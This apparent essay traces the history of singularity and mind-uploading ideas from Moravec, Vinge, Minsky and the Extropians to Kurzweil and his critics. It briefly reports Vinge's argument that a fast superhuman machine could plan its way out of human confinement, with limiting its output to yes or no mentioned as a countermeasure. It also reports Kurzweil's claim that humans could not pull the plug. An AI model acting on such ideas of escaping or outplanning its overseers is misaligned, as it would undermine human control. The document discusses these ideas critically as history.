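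Because the trend is exponential, a large error in estimating the computing power needed to match the brain moves the predicted date less than one might think. Grace reports that the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that imitating a brain at the level of its firing neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations a second. This is 100,000 times Moravec's 1988 estimate, but with computing power growing a thousandfold every twenty years, it would delay the predicted date by only 33 years. Moravec was estimating the power needed to do the brain's job with efficient programs, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom were estimating the power needed to copy its workings, which is the relevant figure for someone who hopes to move into a computer.

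### The robot surgeon

Moravec knew that many readers would not be content to leave the universe to their descendants. In his first essay he offered "the egomaniacs among us" a way to keep up, by moving their minds into machines. The procedure in *After Life* goes like this:

1. The patient lies awake with only the skull numbed. A robot surgeon opens it and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. A cable connects the hand to a computer that is powerful enough to run a human mind.
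2. The hand scans the top few millimetres. It maps their chemistry and records the pulses that pass among the neurons.
3. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this top layer, and feeds it the same signals that the living tissue receives. It adjusts the program until the outputs match almost perfectly.
4. The patient gets a button. While he holds it down, electrodes override the neighbouring neurons so that they receive the program's signals instead of the tissue's. He presses it and releases it a few times and should feel no difference.
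5. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue that no longer does anything, and sucks it out.
6. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. This goes on until the skull is empty.
7. The surgeon lifts out its hand, and the body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark the patient opens his eyes in a new body, in the style, colour and material of his choice.

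In the 1970s version, the surgeon replaced one clump of about 100 neurons at a time. Moravec estimated at the time that the brain had 40 billion neurons, or 400 million clumps. At one clump a second, the operation would have taken nearly 13 years.

The button is meant to reassure the patient, but it can't show whether his experience has changed. The surgeon has tuned the program to send the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, so the parts that control speech will make the patient say "no difference" whatever has happened to his experience. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1992, imagining a patient who goes blind during such an operation and hears his own voice say that he can see. Chalmers has replied that he finds this hard to believe, because the patient would be completely wrong about his own experience although nothing had gone wrong with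 his reasoning.

If the transfer works, the patient can turn up a control labelled "speed" and think a thousand times faster. He can store copies of himself in case of accidents, or travel by laser beam. He can also merge his memories with other people's, and Moravec thought he would, because somebody else would nearly always have better skills and knowledge. The result would be "a gradual erosion of individuality" and eventually a single community mind, to which dolphins, whales and perhaps giant squid might also contribute. So on Moravec's own account, uploading saves a person only for a time.

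### Which one is you?

The obvious objection is that the machine would hold only a copy and the patient would be dead. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec attributed this objection to what he called the body-identity view, that a person is the stuff of a particular body. He proposed "pattern identity" instead, arguing that a person is the pattern and the process going on in a head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly". On this view, the person continues as long as the process does.

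This argument has some merit. The body replaces much of its matter over the years, and nobody thinks a person dies as a result. If a surgeon could swap one neuron for a perfect artificial one, few people would say the patient had died. If the surgeon went on replacing neurons one at a time, it would be hard to say which replacement caused his death.

If a machine scanned the whole brain at once without surgery, a possibility Moravec allowed for, the original could survive alongside the copy. The two can't both be the patient who walked in, because then they would be the same person as each other, and one may be drinking coffee while the other is on a train. There is also no good reason to pick just one, since both qualify if having the right pattern is enough. The problem is harder to notice in the layer-by-layer operation, which destroys the brain as it goes, but it returns if someone runs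 the finished program on two computers.

Moravec replied that both of them are you. He compared a person to a message. He typed "I am not jelly" into his computer, and it ended up in thousands of books, but it was still one message. He argued that two copies of a person are likewise the same person at the moment of copying, so destroying either one then would lose nothing. The copies drift apart as they go on living. Killing one after a short while would be a small loss, but killing one after both had lived for a year would be murdering "a unique human being". Moravec thought the fear of dying when a recent backup exists was left over from evolution and was no better a guide than the fear of flying.

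This reply is consistent, but it changes the subject, because a message, unlike a person, has no point of view. Even a second after the copying, if one copy burns his hand, the other feels nothing. Suppose a clinic scans a man at nine in the morning and asks the man in the old body to report for disposal at noon. By Moravec's reckoning, he would lose three hours of memories. He may well object that he would lose his whole future, and that it does not help him if somebody else has a similar one.

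The philosopher Derek Parfit had given a more careful answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He granted that a person and his copy are two people, but denied that this matters as much as we think. He argued that what we care about in survival is the continuity of our memories, intentions and character, which a copy has. Being copied and destroyed would then be about as good as ordinary survival, which would be less special than we suppose. Parfit found this liberating. Others take it as a reason to doubt that such continuity is all we care about.

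Moravec's advice to rejoice depends on the same theory. Only someone who thinks people are patterns will be comforted that machines have stored those patterns. Even then, Moravec's definition of a person requires a process as well as a pattern, and a record in a data bank is not a process until somebody runs it.

### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has uploaded a person, and nobody can read a living brain in the detail that Moravec's surgeon would need. To map every connection, researchers cut a dead brain into thousands of slices and photograph them under an electron microscope. At the end of 2025, the largest complete brain mapped this way was a fruit fly's. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of one female fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, around 600,000 times as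 many. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with about half a billion connections, but a whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger.

A map of a brain's wiring is also far from enough to reproduce a mind. Biologists have had the wiring of a small worm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't simulate everything the worm does, partly because the map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals in the body change it. Philip Shiu and colleagues had more encouraging results with the fly in 2024. They turned its wiring into a computer model, using the same simplified neuron throughout, and correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and start the fly feeding. But their model does not learn, and it would not preserve anything a particular fly had learned.

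### Vinge gives the event its name

Moravec and Vernor Vinge read each other's work. Moravec thought Vinge's short novel *True Names* (1981) described an unusually gentle version of uploading, in which an old woman with advancing senility writes programs to take over each mental ability as she loses it, hoping to finish before she dies. Vinge in turn relied on Moravec's figures for the brain. Vinge had used the word "singularity" in a one-page article for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, where he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. His 1993 paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA established the name.

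Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might merge with their computers. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes made him more confident that it would happen, although, as he noted, the first three depend on better computer hardware and so could fail together.

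Vinge, who died in 2024, wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results "within thirty years" for thirty years. As of 2026, the window has four years left. He also wrote that if he was wrong, the growth of computing power would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could no longer cope with the complexity of their own designs. Processor clock speeds did stall in about 2005, but manufacturers kept total computing power rising by running many processors side by side. The levelling off he described has therefore not appeared, but that does not show that his forecast is correct.

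Vinge thought nobody could prevent or confine such a machine because its builders would be competing and it would think so fast. A machine running at a million times human speed would have about 2,700 years to plan for each day that passed for its keepers. To counter this, they could limit its output to yes or no. Vinge would presumably have replied, as he did to built-in rules, that rivals would build a freer machine. His argument against confinement therefore depends on competition, and it is no stronger than his argument against a ban.

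When Vinge discussed human extinction, he quoted Drexler's suggestion that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. He also imagined minds of roughly human ability surviving as components of larger ones, some of them with a single-minded dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital" today. He took some comfort from a rule he attributed to Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it and that it was hard to say what the superior would gain from it.

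Unlike Moravec, Vinge did not tell people to rejoice. He thought they could still choose how the Singularity started, and he recommended work on tools that make people cleverer. He also proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers began to allow this in 1998, and for some years a player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that the human partner adds little or nothing. Chess is a narrow case, but it illustrates Moravec's parasitic drag fairly well, and it gives little encouragement to people who hope to keep up with machines by merging with them.

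Vinge had a deeper worry about the good outcomes. He wrote that a mind that stays the same size cannot live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would look more like a repeating loop of tape than a person. It would have to grow, and once it was large enough it might feel no kinship with the person it began as. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit into "the classical frame of good and evil", since our ethics is based on separate minds that communicate slowly. That may be true of those who live in the new era, but it doesn't help the people deciding now whether to bring it about. They are still separate minds that communicate slowly, and they have to judge by the standards they have.

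### Minsky's children

The case for robot heirs reached a much larger public in October 1994, when *Scientific American* published *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* by Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Minsky (1994) observed that medicine had lengthened the average life without raising the maximum of about 115 years. He thought people would live longer than that only by replacing worn-out body parts, eventually including every part of the brain. Tiny machines that place atoms one by one would make this practical. A million of them, each assembling a thousand parts a second, could build a brain of a trillion parts in about 17 minutes.

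Minsky also thought that humanity had reached a plateau, because nobody had clearly surpassed Shakespeare or Archimedes. He pointed to experiments, reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, which suggested that people commit only about two bits a second to lasting memory. At that rate, twelve hours a day for a hundred years would produce about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. The experiments measured what people could later recognise or recall of the words, pictures and music they had been given. That is not obviously the same as what makes one person different from another, so the figure does not show that a mind would be easy to copy. Minsky saw no reason why skills such as painting or skiing should need much more memory, but admitted that nobody had a good estimate.

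When Minsky tried these ideas on audiences, at least three quarters of them seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether living for five hundred years would be boring, and what they would do after their friends had died. His scientist friends said they could use many centuries. Minsky found the majority's answer worrying and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. Informal reactions to a lecture are weak evidence, but he treated the majority's view as a sign that something was wrong with them and never considered that they might have understood the offer and turned it down.

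"Will robots inherit the earth? Yes, but they will be our children", Minsky concluded. He disliked talk of "us" and "them", and in the article he moves without warning between people who replace their own brains and new minds that people design from scratch. Someone who has replaced her brain might claim to be the same person, but a machine designed from scratch is someone else, and calling it a child does not settle whether anyone should make way for it. Minsky ended by saying that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and must not let their work go to waste. Fedorov had also believed that the living owe a debt to the dead, but he proposed to bring the dead back to life.

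### The Extropians

A small group in California built a movement around these texts. According to the writer R. U. Sirius, in an interview in Reason's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Transhumanism and the Singularity*, transhumanism became self-conscious and organised with the Extropians in the late 1980s. Their leading figure, Max More, edited the magazine *Extropy* with a friend who signed himself T. O. Morrow. The first issue came out in 1988 in 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, and an e-mail list followed in 1991. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

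The Extropians drew on Moravec's work. The magazine reviewed *Mind Children* in its second issue, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, and later printed articles by him. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* includes *Mind Children* in the group's list of ten basic books, alongside Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Moravec also contributed a paper, *The Age of Robots* (1994), to the Extropians' first conference in April 1994.

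The extropians were few, and outsiders found them comic. The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* recalls their special handshake, and most people who had heard of them learned of them from an early issue of *Wired*. In *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan (1995), a reporter for the *Observer*, visited a Los Angeles flat where a charming young man called Jay Prime Positive described the body he wanted after his upload. But many people who later shaped the argument about AI passed through the group. The EA Forum post *a double feature on the extropians* names Bostrom, Drexler and Minsky among its prominent members, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, and Robin Hanson, who became an economist.

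The Extropians wanted to become machines themselves, like the people Moravec called egomaniacs, rather than have humanity step aside. Their politics was libertarian. The FAQ promises to "live and let live", which meant that nobody would be forced to upload. It also holds that progress requires selection and that enforced equality leads to stagnation, which implied little duty to help those who fell behind. In *Extropy* in 1994, Hanson worked out what that might mean. In a passage quoted in *Pattern Identity*, he described how small, fast uploads could live by the billion in a single high-rise building, under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. Since anyone could copy a good worker at little cost, he expected wages to fall towards the cost of running one more copy, which would be too little for anyone with a biological body to live on.

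## Ray Kurzweil's curves and dates, 1999 to 2026

Moravec and Vinge wrote mostly for roboticists and readers of science fiction. Ray Kurzweil took their idea to the general public. He was already well known for inventing machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, and his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) became a best-seller. A profile, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), credits it with reviving a neglected debate about machine intelligence. *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005, and Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that it had been number one on Amazon in science and philosophy. *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out in 2024.

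Kurzweil is best known for two forecasts. He expects AI to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. By 2045, he thinks, people will merge with machines and so "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". He calls this second change the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes both forecasts. The first dates from his 1999 book and the second from his 2005 book, and he repeated both in 2024.

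### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) set out the argument behind the dates in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He claimed that evolution uses the products of one stage to make the next, so each stage goes faster than the last. Cells took billions of years to appear, humans a few million years, and the World Wide Web less than ten years. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution and estimated that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade.

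From this he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The first decade, at double speed, would bring 20 years' worth, the second 40, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. The sum is right, but there is no unit for measuring progress, so it is hard to say how anyone could tell whether a decade had brought 40 years' worth or 15.

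Kurzweil's evidence was stronger for computers. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy on 49 machines built during the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The trend had continued through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

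His model of this growth has two assumptions. Call the knowledge of how to build computers *W* and the computing power that a fixed sum buys *V*:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *a* × *W*.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: growth of *W* = *b* × *V*.

Putting the first into the second gives

growth of *W* = *ab* × *W*.

Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, as money does at compound interest, and the result is an exponential curve. To explain why the doublings were getting shorter, Kurzweil added that spending on computers also grows exponentially. If *N* is that spending, the second assumption becomes growth of *W* = *b* × *N* × *V*. The percentage growth rate is then no longer constant but itself rises exponentially, which makes the curve a double exponential. (Kurzweil made a slip in solving this equation, and the formula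 he printed grows more slowly than a double exponential. The formula he fitted to the 49 machines is a true one.)

The whole argument depends on the second assumption, that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Good's intelligence explosion needed a similar premise. If ideas get harder to find, the rate at which knowledge grows might be proportional only to the square root of what people already know. A quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year would then reach 36 after a century, compared with 22,026 if its growth rate were proportional to the quantity itself.

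### Fast growth and infinite growth

Neither of Kurzweil's curves ever reaches infinity. To do so, a quantity must grow even faster, for instance at a rate proportional to its own square, which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth. The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. In the double exponential column, spending also grows by 5 per cent a year.

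| Years | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 | infinite |
| 50 | 148 | 5 billion | no value |
| 100 | 22,026 | about 10¹²⁸ | no value |

The hyperbolic quantity takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and so on, so all its doublings fit into ten years. In the double exponential column the doublings also get shorter, from six years for the first to about ten weeks for the hundredth. But they shrink so slowly that the total time they take grows without limit, so the quantity is still finite at any date.

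The historian Michael Bess argues in *Appendix L* that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd. If progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on, the intervals add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028. This is a good objection to doubling times that keep halving, but Kurzweil's equations do not require that. He wrote in 2001 that "growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the Singularity would look like a break only to people who could not keep up.

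Kurzweil chose 2045 in his 2005 book because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. The mathematics doesn't determine the year, since a threshold of a million or a trillion would give a different one from the same curve.

### The population that was to become infinite

A hyperbolic forecast does give a date, and a famous one fell due in 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois. He and his colleagues observed that most animals compete for food, so that crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and work together against nature, and the authors supposed that a larger population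 would therefore grow faster per head. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, writes out the resulting equation, in which growth is roughly proportional to the square of the population. The fitted curve was

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)⁰·⁹⁹.

As the year approaches 2026.87, the bracket approaches zero and the population goes to infinity. The decimal corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek, and the authors put the uncertainty at five and a half years either way. They also ran the curve backwards and calculated that the first human would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Science News covered the prediction in 1960 under the title *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*.

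The formula fitted two thousand years of population estimates closely, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The authors calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years. The next table compares the formula with later United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
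| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

In 2026 there are about 8.3 billion people.

The population fell below the curve because people had fewer children. To stay on it, the population had to grow by 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3 per cent in 1994 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and is now below 1 per cent. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have a little over two today. Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that better living conditions would go on producing larger populations, but as people became richer and better educated and lost fewer children to disease, they chose smaller families. Von Foerster's group had recommended families of just over two children to avoid doomsday. They expected this to need some "control mechanism", and thought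 governments might use heavy taxes.

Population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, some thirty years after its growth rate had begun to fall. A curve can therefore keep matching the data for decades after the mechanism behind it has stopped working. Anyone who judged the theory by its fit would have had no warning of this until the warning was almost useless.

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that slower population growth put off the technological Singularity. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes a loop in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. When population growth slowed, greater wealth no longer produced more researchers in the same way. AI might restore the loop, since a company can buy computers much faster than parents can raise scientists. Alexander called this very speculative in an opening note, which the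 SSC Podcast (2019) also included. The loop would still depend on chip factories, power stations and laboratory experiments, which would not automatically double when the number of researchers did.

### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also applied his law to the whole of history. He plotted great events, from the origin of life to the computer, and showed that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. But somebody has to choose the events, and the choice can produce the pattern. Suppose a historian remembers one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, and so on down to ten. Each gap is then a tenth of the one before, so history seems to accelerate towards the present, as it would have for a historian using the same method in 1500.

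Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists, including some from encyclopaedias and museums, and finding the same trend in each. This addresses the suspicion that he picked the events to suit himself, but it does not remove the bias towards recent events, because the lists' compilers all looked back from roughly the same date.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued on his blog, The Technium, that the Singularity always seems near because an exponential curve looks much the same from any point on it, with a long flat past and a steep future. Kurzweil conceded in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". This fits his mathematics, but it makes the title of his book *The Singularity Is Near* harder to interpret.

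The physicist Theodore Modis compiled one of the data sets that Kurzweil used, a list of 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Modis (2012) argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth follows an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. Its rate of growth depends on both how much growth has happened and how much remains. When an S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 15 per cent higher, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other, even though the quantity can then grow to only seven or eight times its size.

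Kurzweil had already accepted that each technology follows an S-curve. He argued that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so the overall trend continues. He thought physical limits would eventually stop it, but not in this century. Modis answered that such a chain of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, also noted that Kurzweil admits every exponential levels off. All three men therefore believe in a ceiling but disagree about how far away it is, and they cannot work that out from the shape of the curve so far.

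Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off. Based on Intel's largest chip that year, that meant a maximum of roughly 25 billion. Apple put 57 billion into a laptop processor in 2021. He had also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall for a time at a third of the population. More than two thirds of the world's people are now online.

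Modis (2024) proposed a more direct test in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, extending both an exponential and an S-curve from his 28 milestones. On the exponential, new milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021; on the S-curve, they were due in 2033 and 2078. Modis saw nothing after about 1995 comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concluded that the exponential had failed.

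Five missing milestones count against an accelerating series, but Modis decides what qualifies as a milestone, just as Kurzweil did. Modis suggests in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. If later historians date that cluster from ChatGPT's release in 2022, it came 13 years after the first date predicted by the exponential and 11 years before the first date predicted by the S-curve.

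### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the forecast on different grounds in *MIT Technology Review*. The Singularity Summit, an annual meeting of believers, was about to open in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Allen and Greaves pointed out that fast computers are not enough, because somebody also has to write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides their case into three routes: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

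Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake, the idea that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In the extracts that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they argue that progress in understanding the brain comes in unpredictable flashes between long stretches of laboratory work, rather than doubling on a regular schedule.

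There is good evidence for a brake of this kind. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The finding is also consistent with Kurzweil's model, because companies kept the doubling going by committing more resources to it, as he predicts in the second half of the model.

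Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book. Elsewhere he had argued that the brain's design is much simpler than it looks, because it has to fit into the genome. A human genome holds about three billion chemical letters, or some 750 million bytes. He estimated that removing the repetition shrinks it to between 30 and 100 million bytes, which is smaller than many ordinary computer programs.

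In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers replied that a seed does not contain everything that grows from it, because cells, chemistry and experience add information at each step of development. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in a processor and using that count to set an upper limit on the complexity of all the software that people will ever run on it.

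Myers is right that the genome does not explain how a brain works, but the history of AI since then supports a weaker version of Kurzweil's point. The program that trains a large language model is short compared with the model it produces, and most of the model's complexity comes from the text it learns from. Engineers built these models by the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, with little help from brain science. Allen and Greaves were largely right about how slowly neuroscience would move, but wrong to expect AI to move as slowly. Aaronson was largely right that the more exotic predictions were less likely to come true than enthusiasts supposed. Kurzweil, who had called copying the design of the brain the "most compelling" way to get the software, was wrong about the route.

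### Merging instead of being replaced

Kurzweil told his readers that they would become part of the machines, and so would not need the robot heirs that Moravec had told people to be glad of. In his account, robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to artificial intelligence. Other minds would start as copies of human brains running on computers and grow from there. By the end of the century nobody would be able to clearly distinguish human from machine, and civilisation would "remain human".

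Many readers find Kurzweil reassuring because he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge, which The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* treats as his signature idea. His own figures make the merger less reassuring, since in a brain enhanced a trillionfold, the original brain does one part in a trillion of the thinking. Kurzweil himself asks how such a brain would differ from a computer that began as a scan of one. To call the result the same person, one has to accept Moravec's view that a person is a pattern that can grow and change its material without ending. Kurzweil accepts this view, though he acknowledged in 2001 that whether the copy "is really me" remained an open question.

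The dates are also a problem. Kurzweil expects machines to match people by 2029 and wrote that once a computer reaches the human level it "will necessarily soar past it". He puts the full merger sixteen years later. In between, machines would be cleverer than people but not yet joined to them, and the promise of merging doesn't explain why those machines would wait.

Kurzweil gives people who refuse to merge with machines a modest place in his scheme. The superhuman minds would appear to them as "transcendent servants", and would need only a trivial part of their power to look after this "revered biological legacy". This again assumes that the machines are benevolent, and Kurzweil gives no reason why their reverence should last.

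Kurzweil wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and called it an illusion that humans could pull the plug. People "would have to repeal capitalism" and every form of economic competition to stop progress, he argued. He also approved of the outcome. He held that the purpose of life is to evolve, that evolution moves towards what people have called God, and that the Singularity is therefore the goal of civilisation. Critics have cited this passage as evidence of a religion. Kurzweil insisted that his forecast rested on economics and not on destiny. The two arguments are separate, because a reader could accept every curve in the essay and still deny that life has a purpose or that its purpose is to evolve.

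### How the dates look in 2026

Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 86 per cent correct or essentially correct. An author is not the best judge of whether his own predictions came close enough, but Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains several specific enough for others to check.

| Kurzweil's forecast in 2001 | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches his estimate for one brain | By 2010 | 2013 |
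| Shrinking transistors reaches its limit | By 2019 | Makers were still shrinking them in 2025, more slowly |
| Computers read and understand documents on their own | 2010s | Language models did much of this from about 2020; people dispute the word "understand" |
| $1,000 of computing matches one brain | About 2023 | Not by 2025 |
| Robots the size of blood cells can scan a brain from inside | By 2030 | Nobody has built one |

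For the fourth line, Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's largest estimate. A consumer graphics card from 2025 does about 100 trillion, or 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure. It can do the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use at least ten times faster, but that is still below his figure. Kurzweil expected the yearly doubling to speed up, but it has slowed down, so the double exponential no longer describes the price of computing.

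His forecast for 2029 has held up better than his forecasts about hardware. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of Turing's imitation test, in which judges question each candidate for two hours. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. A five-minute test is much easier to pass than a two-hour one, but few researchers in 2002 would have expected a computer to do even this well.

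A machine that can pass for a person in conversation still cannot "do everything that any human being can do". In 2025 AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, but a year later nobody could buy a robot that could mend the plumbing in an unfamiliar house. Riemer and Peter's point about uneven abilities applies here, because a single human skill that machines lack in 2029 would make the forecast false as Kurzweil words it. If he means only mental work, or work at a screen, he has a much better chance of being right.

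Altman and Clark declared in 2026 that the Singularity had begun, nineteen years before Kurzweil's date, but neither of them meant the merger he predicted. Marcus denied that it had arrived in any sense, and other experts have given later dates than Kurzweil even for the earlier step, which he expected by 2029. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the even chance at 2060. When the question was instead about the automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date moved to 2116. Forecasts that shift this much with a year's news or a change of wording are weak evidence for or against 2029.

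There is much less evidence for Kurzweil's date for merging with machines. In January 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put its first implant into a human brain. The implant has about a thousand electrodes, while the brain has 86 billion neurons. It helps paralysed people by letting them move a cursor by thinking, but it adds nothing to their intelligence. To meet Kurzweil's date of 2045, engineers would have to get from there to a billionfold gain in intelligence in nineteen years. Faster computers would not be enough, because surgeons and regulators would also have to establish at each step that the implants were safe for healthy people.

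## Humanist critics and the comparison with religion, 1976 to 2026

Modis, Allen and Greaves doubted that machines would do what Kurzweil predicted. Other critics objected to the goal, or to the view of human beings behind it. Three of them, Joseph Weizenbaum, Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier, had made their names in computing, so nobody could easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology.

### Weizenbaum and the work computers should not do

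Weizenbaum fled Nazi Germany as a boy and later taught computer science at MIT, where Minsky was a colleague. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into questions. If someone typed that she was unhappy, it might ask how long she had been unhappy. ELIZA understood nothing, but people confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write it for months and still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists proposed that such programs could treat several hundred patients an hour. The reaction to ELIZA moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), according to ben-Aaron's *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985).

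In his 1976 book, Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some might even be correct. He objected that computers "ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). The Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a calculation that someone can program, while choosing takes judgement, which draws on things like compassion. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he thought people should not give them work that demands wisdom.

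John McCarthy, another founder of AI, had asked Weizenbaum what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. It is a good question, because if compassion means taking certain facts about a defendant into account, a program could do that too. Weizenbaum had a better answer when he considered the person being treated or judged. He wrote in 1976 that a surgeon has to keep some psychological distance from the body he is cutting, but that nobody should ever lead a patient to see himself as a mere object. He feared that therapy by computer would do that. A defendant may likewise want a judge who could one day be put on trial herself, and this reason does not weaken as programs become more accurate. It is less persuasive for a patient whose only alternative to a program is no therapy.

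Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to avoid two kinds of research. The first was work he thought should disgust every civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second was work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, such as speech recognition. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *And finally …*, lists his reasons for opposing speech recognition: it might cost too much even for a large hospital, the navy might use it to control ships, and governments might use it to monitor telephones. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, finds the case against such research weaker than the rest of Weizenbaum's argument.

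Speech recognition now costs almost nothing and helps people who cannot type, and brain implants help people who are paralysed. But Weizenbaum was right about telephone surveillance. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency had software for turning recorded calls into searchable text. His rule would still have been a bad one, because people can rarely foresee all the side effects of important research.

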